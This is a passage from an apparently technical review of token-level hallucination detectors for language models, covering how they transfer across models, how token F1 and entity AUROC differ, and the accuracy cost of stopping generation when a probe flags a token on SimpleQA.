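The detector transfers unevenly to other models and subjects. When trained only on mathematics written by GPT-4o-mini, the 8B version scored 0.41 on MATH-500 solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 0.49 and 0.41 on two sets of programming problems that GPT-4o-mini had answered. Adding programming examples to the training data raised the programming scores to 0.74 and 0.70 but left the score on Gemini's mathematics almost unchanged, at 0.42.

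#### F1 over tokens and AUROC over entities

An F1 of 0.65 can't be compared with Obeso and colleagues' AUROC of about 0.90, because F1 depends on the threshold and on how common errors are. A detector that flags 60% of false tokens and 2% of the others has an F1 of 0.71 if a fifth of all tokens are false, but only 0.47 if one in fifty is false.

Token scores also give long errors more weight. Suppose an answer contains one false clause of 40 tokens and nine false one-token names. A detector that gives 1 to every token in the clause and 0 to everything else finds 40 of the 49 false tokens with no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.90. But it finds only one of the ten errors, and its AUROC over entities is 0.55.

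TokenHD's token-level AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90 is closer in form to Obeso and colleagues' figure, but it measures something different. It compares false tokens with all other tokens in wrong solutions, including background tokens, and excludes correct solutions.

### Stopping when any token scores too high

Obeso and colleagues tested a much simpler way to use a detector while the model writes, one that doesn't require anyone to mark spans. Five models answered questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, while a LoRA probe scored each token. As soon as any token scored above 0.5, the program stopped the model and replaced the answer with an abstention such as "I don't know".

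For Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. Converting these rates into answers per 1,000 questions shows the cost more clearly:

| Model | Correct, no stopping | Correct, with stopping | Wrong, no stopping | Wrong, with stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 11 | 81 | 11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 212 | 96 | 549 | 95 |
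| Mistral-Small-24B | 55 | 29 | 240 | 47 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54 | 21 | 544 | 71 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44 | 13 | 750 | 99 |

Stopping removes 80% to 87% of the wrong answers but also 46% to 71% of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss too large for practical use. A higher threshold would keep more correct answers but let more wrong ones through.

The rule takes the maximum over everything written so far, so false alarms become more likely as an answer gets longer. Gemma's long answers in Prasad and colleagues' experiment contained 17.5 false entities on average, so even a perfect probe would stop nearly every answer and discard its true claims too. The program must also either hold back the text until the answer is complete or delete words the reader has already seen.
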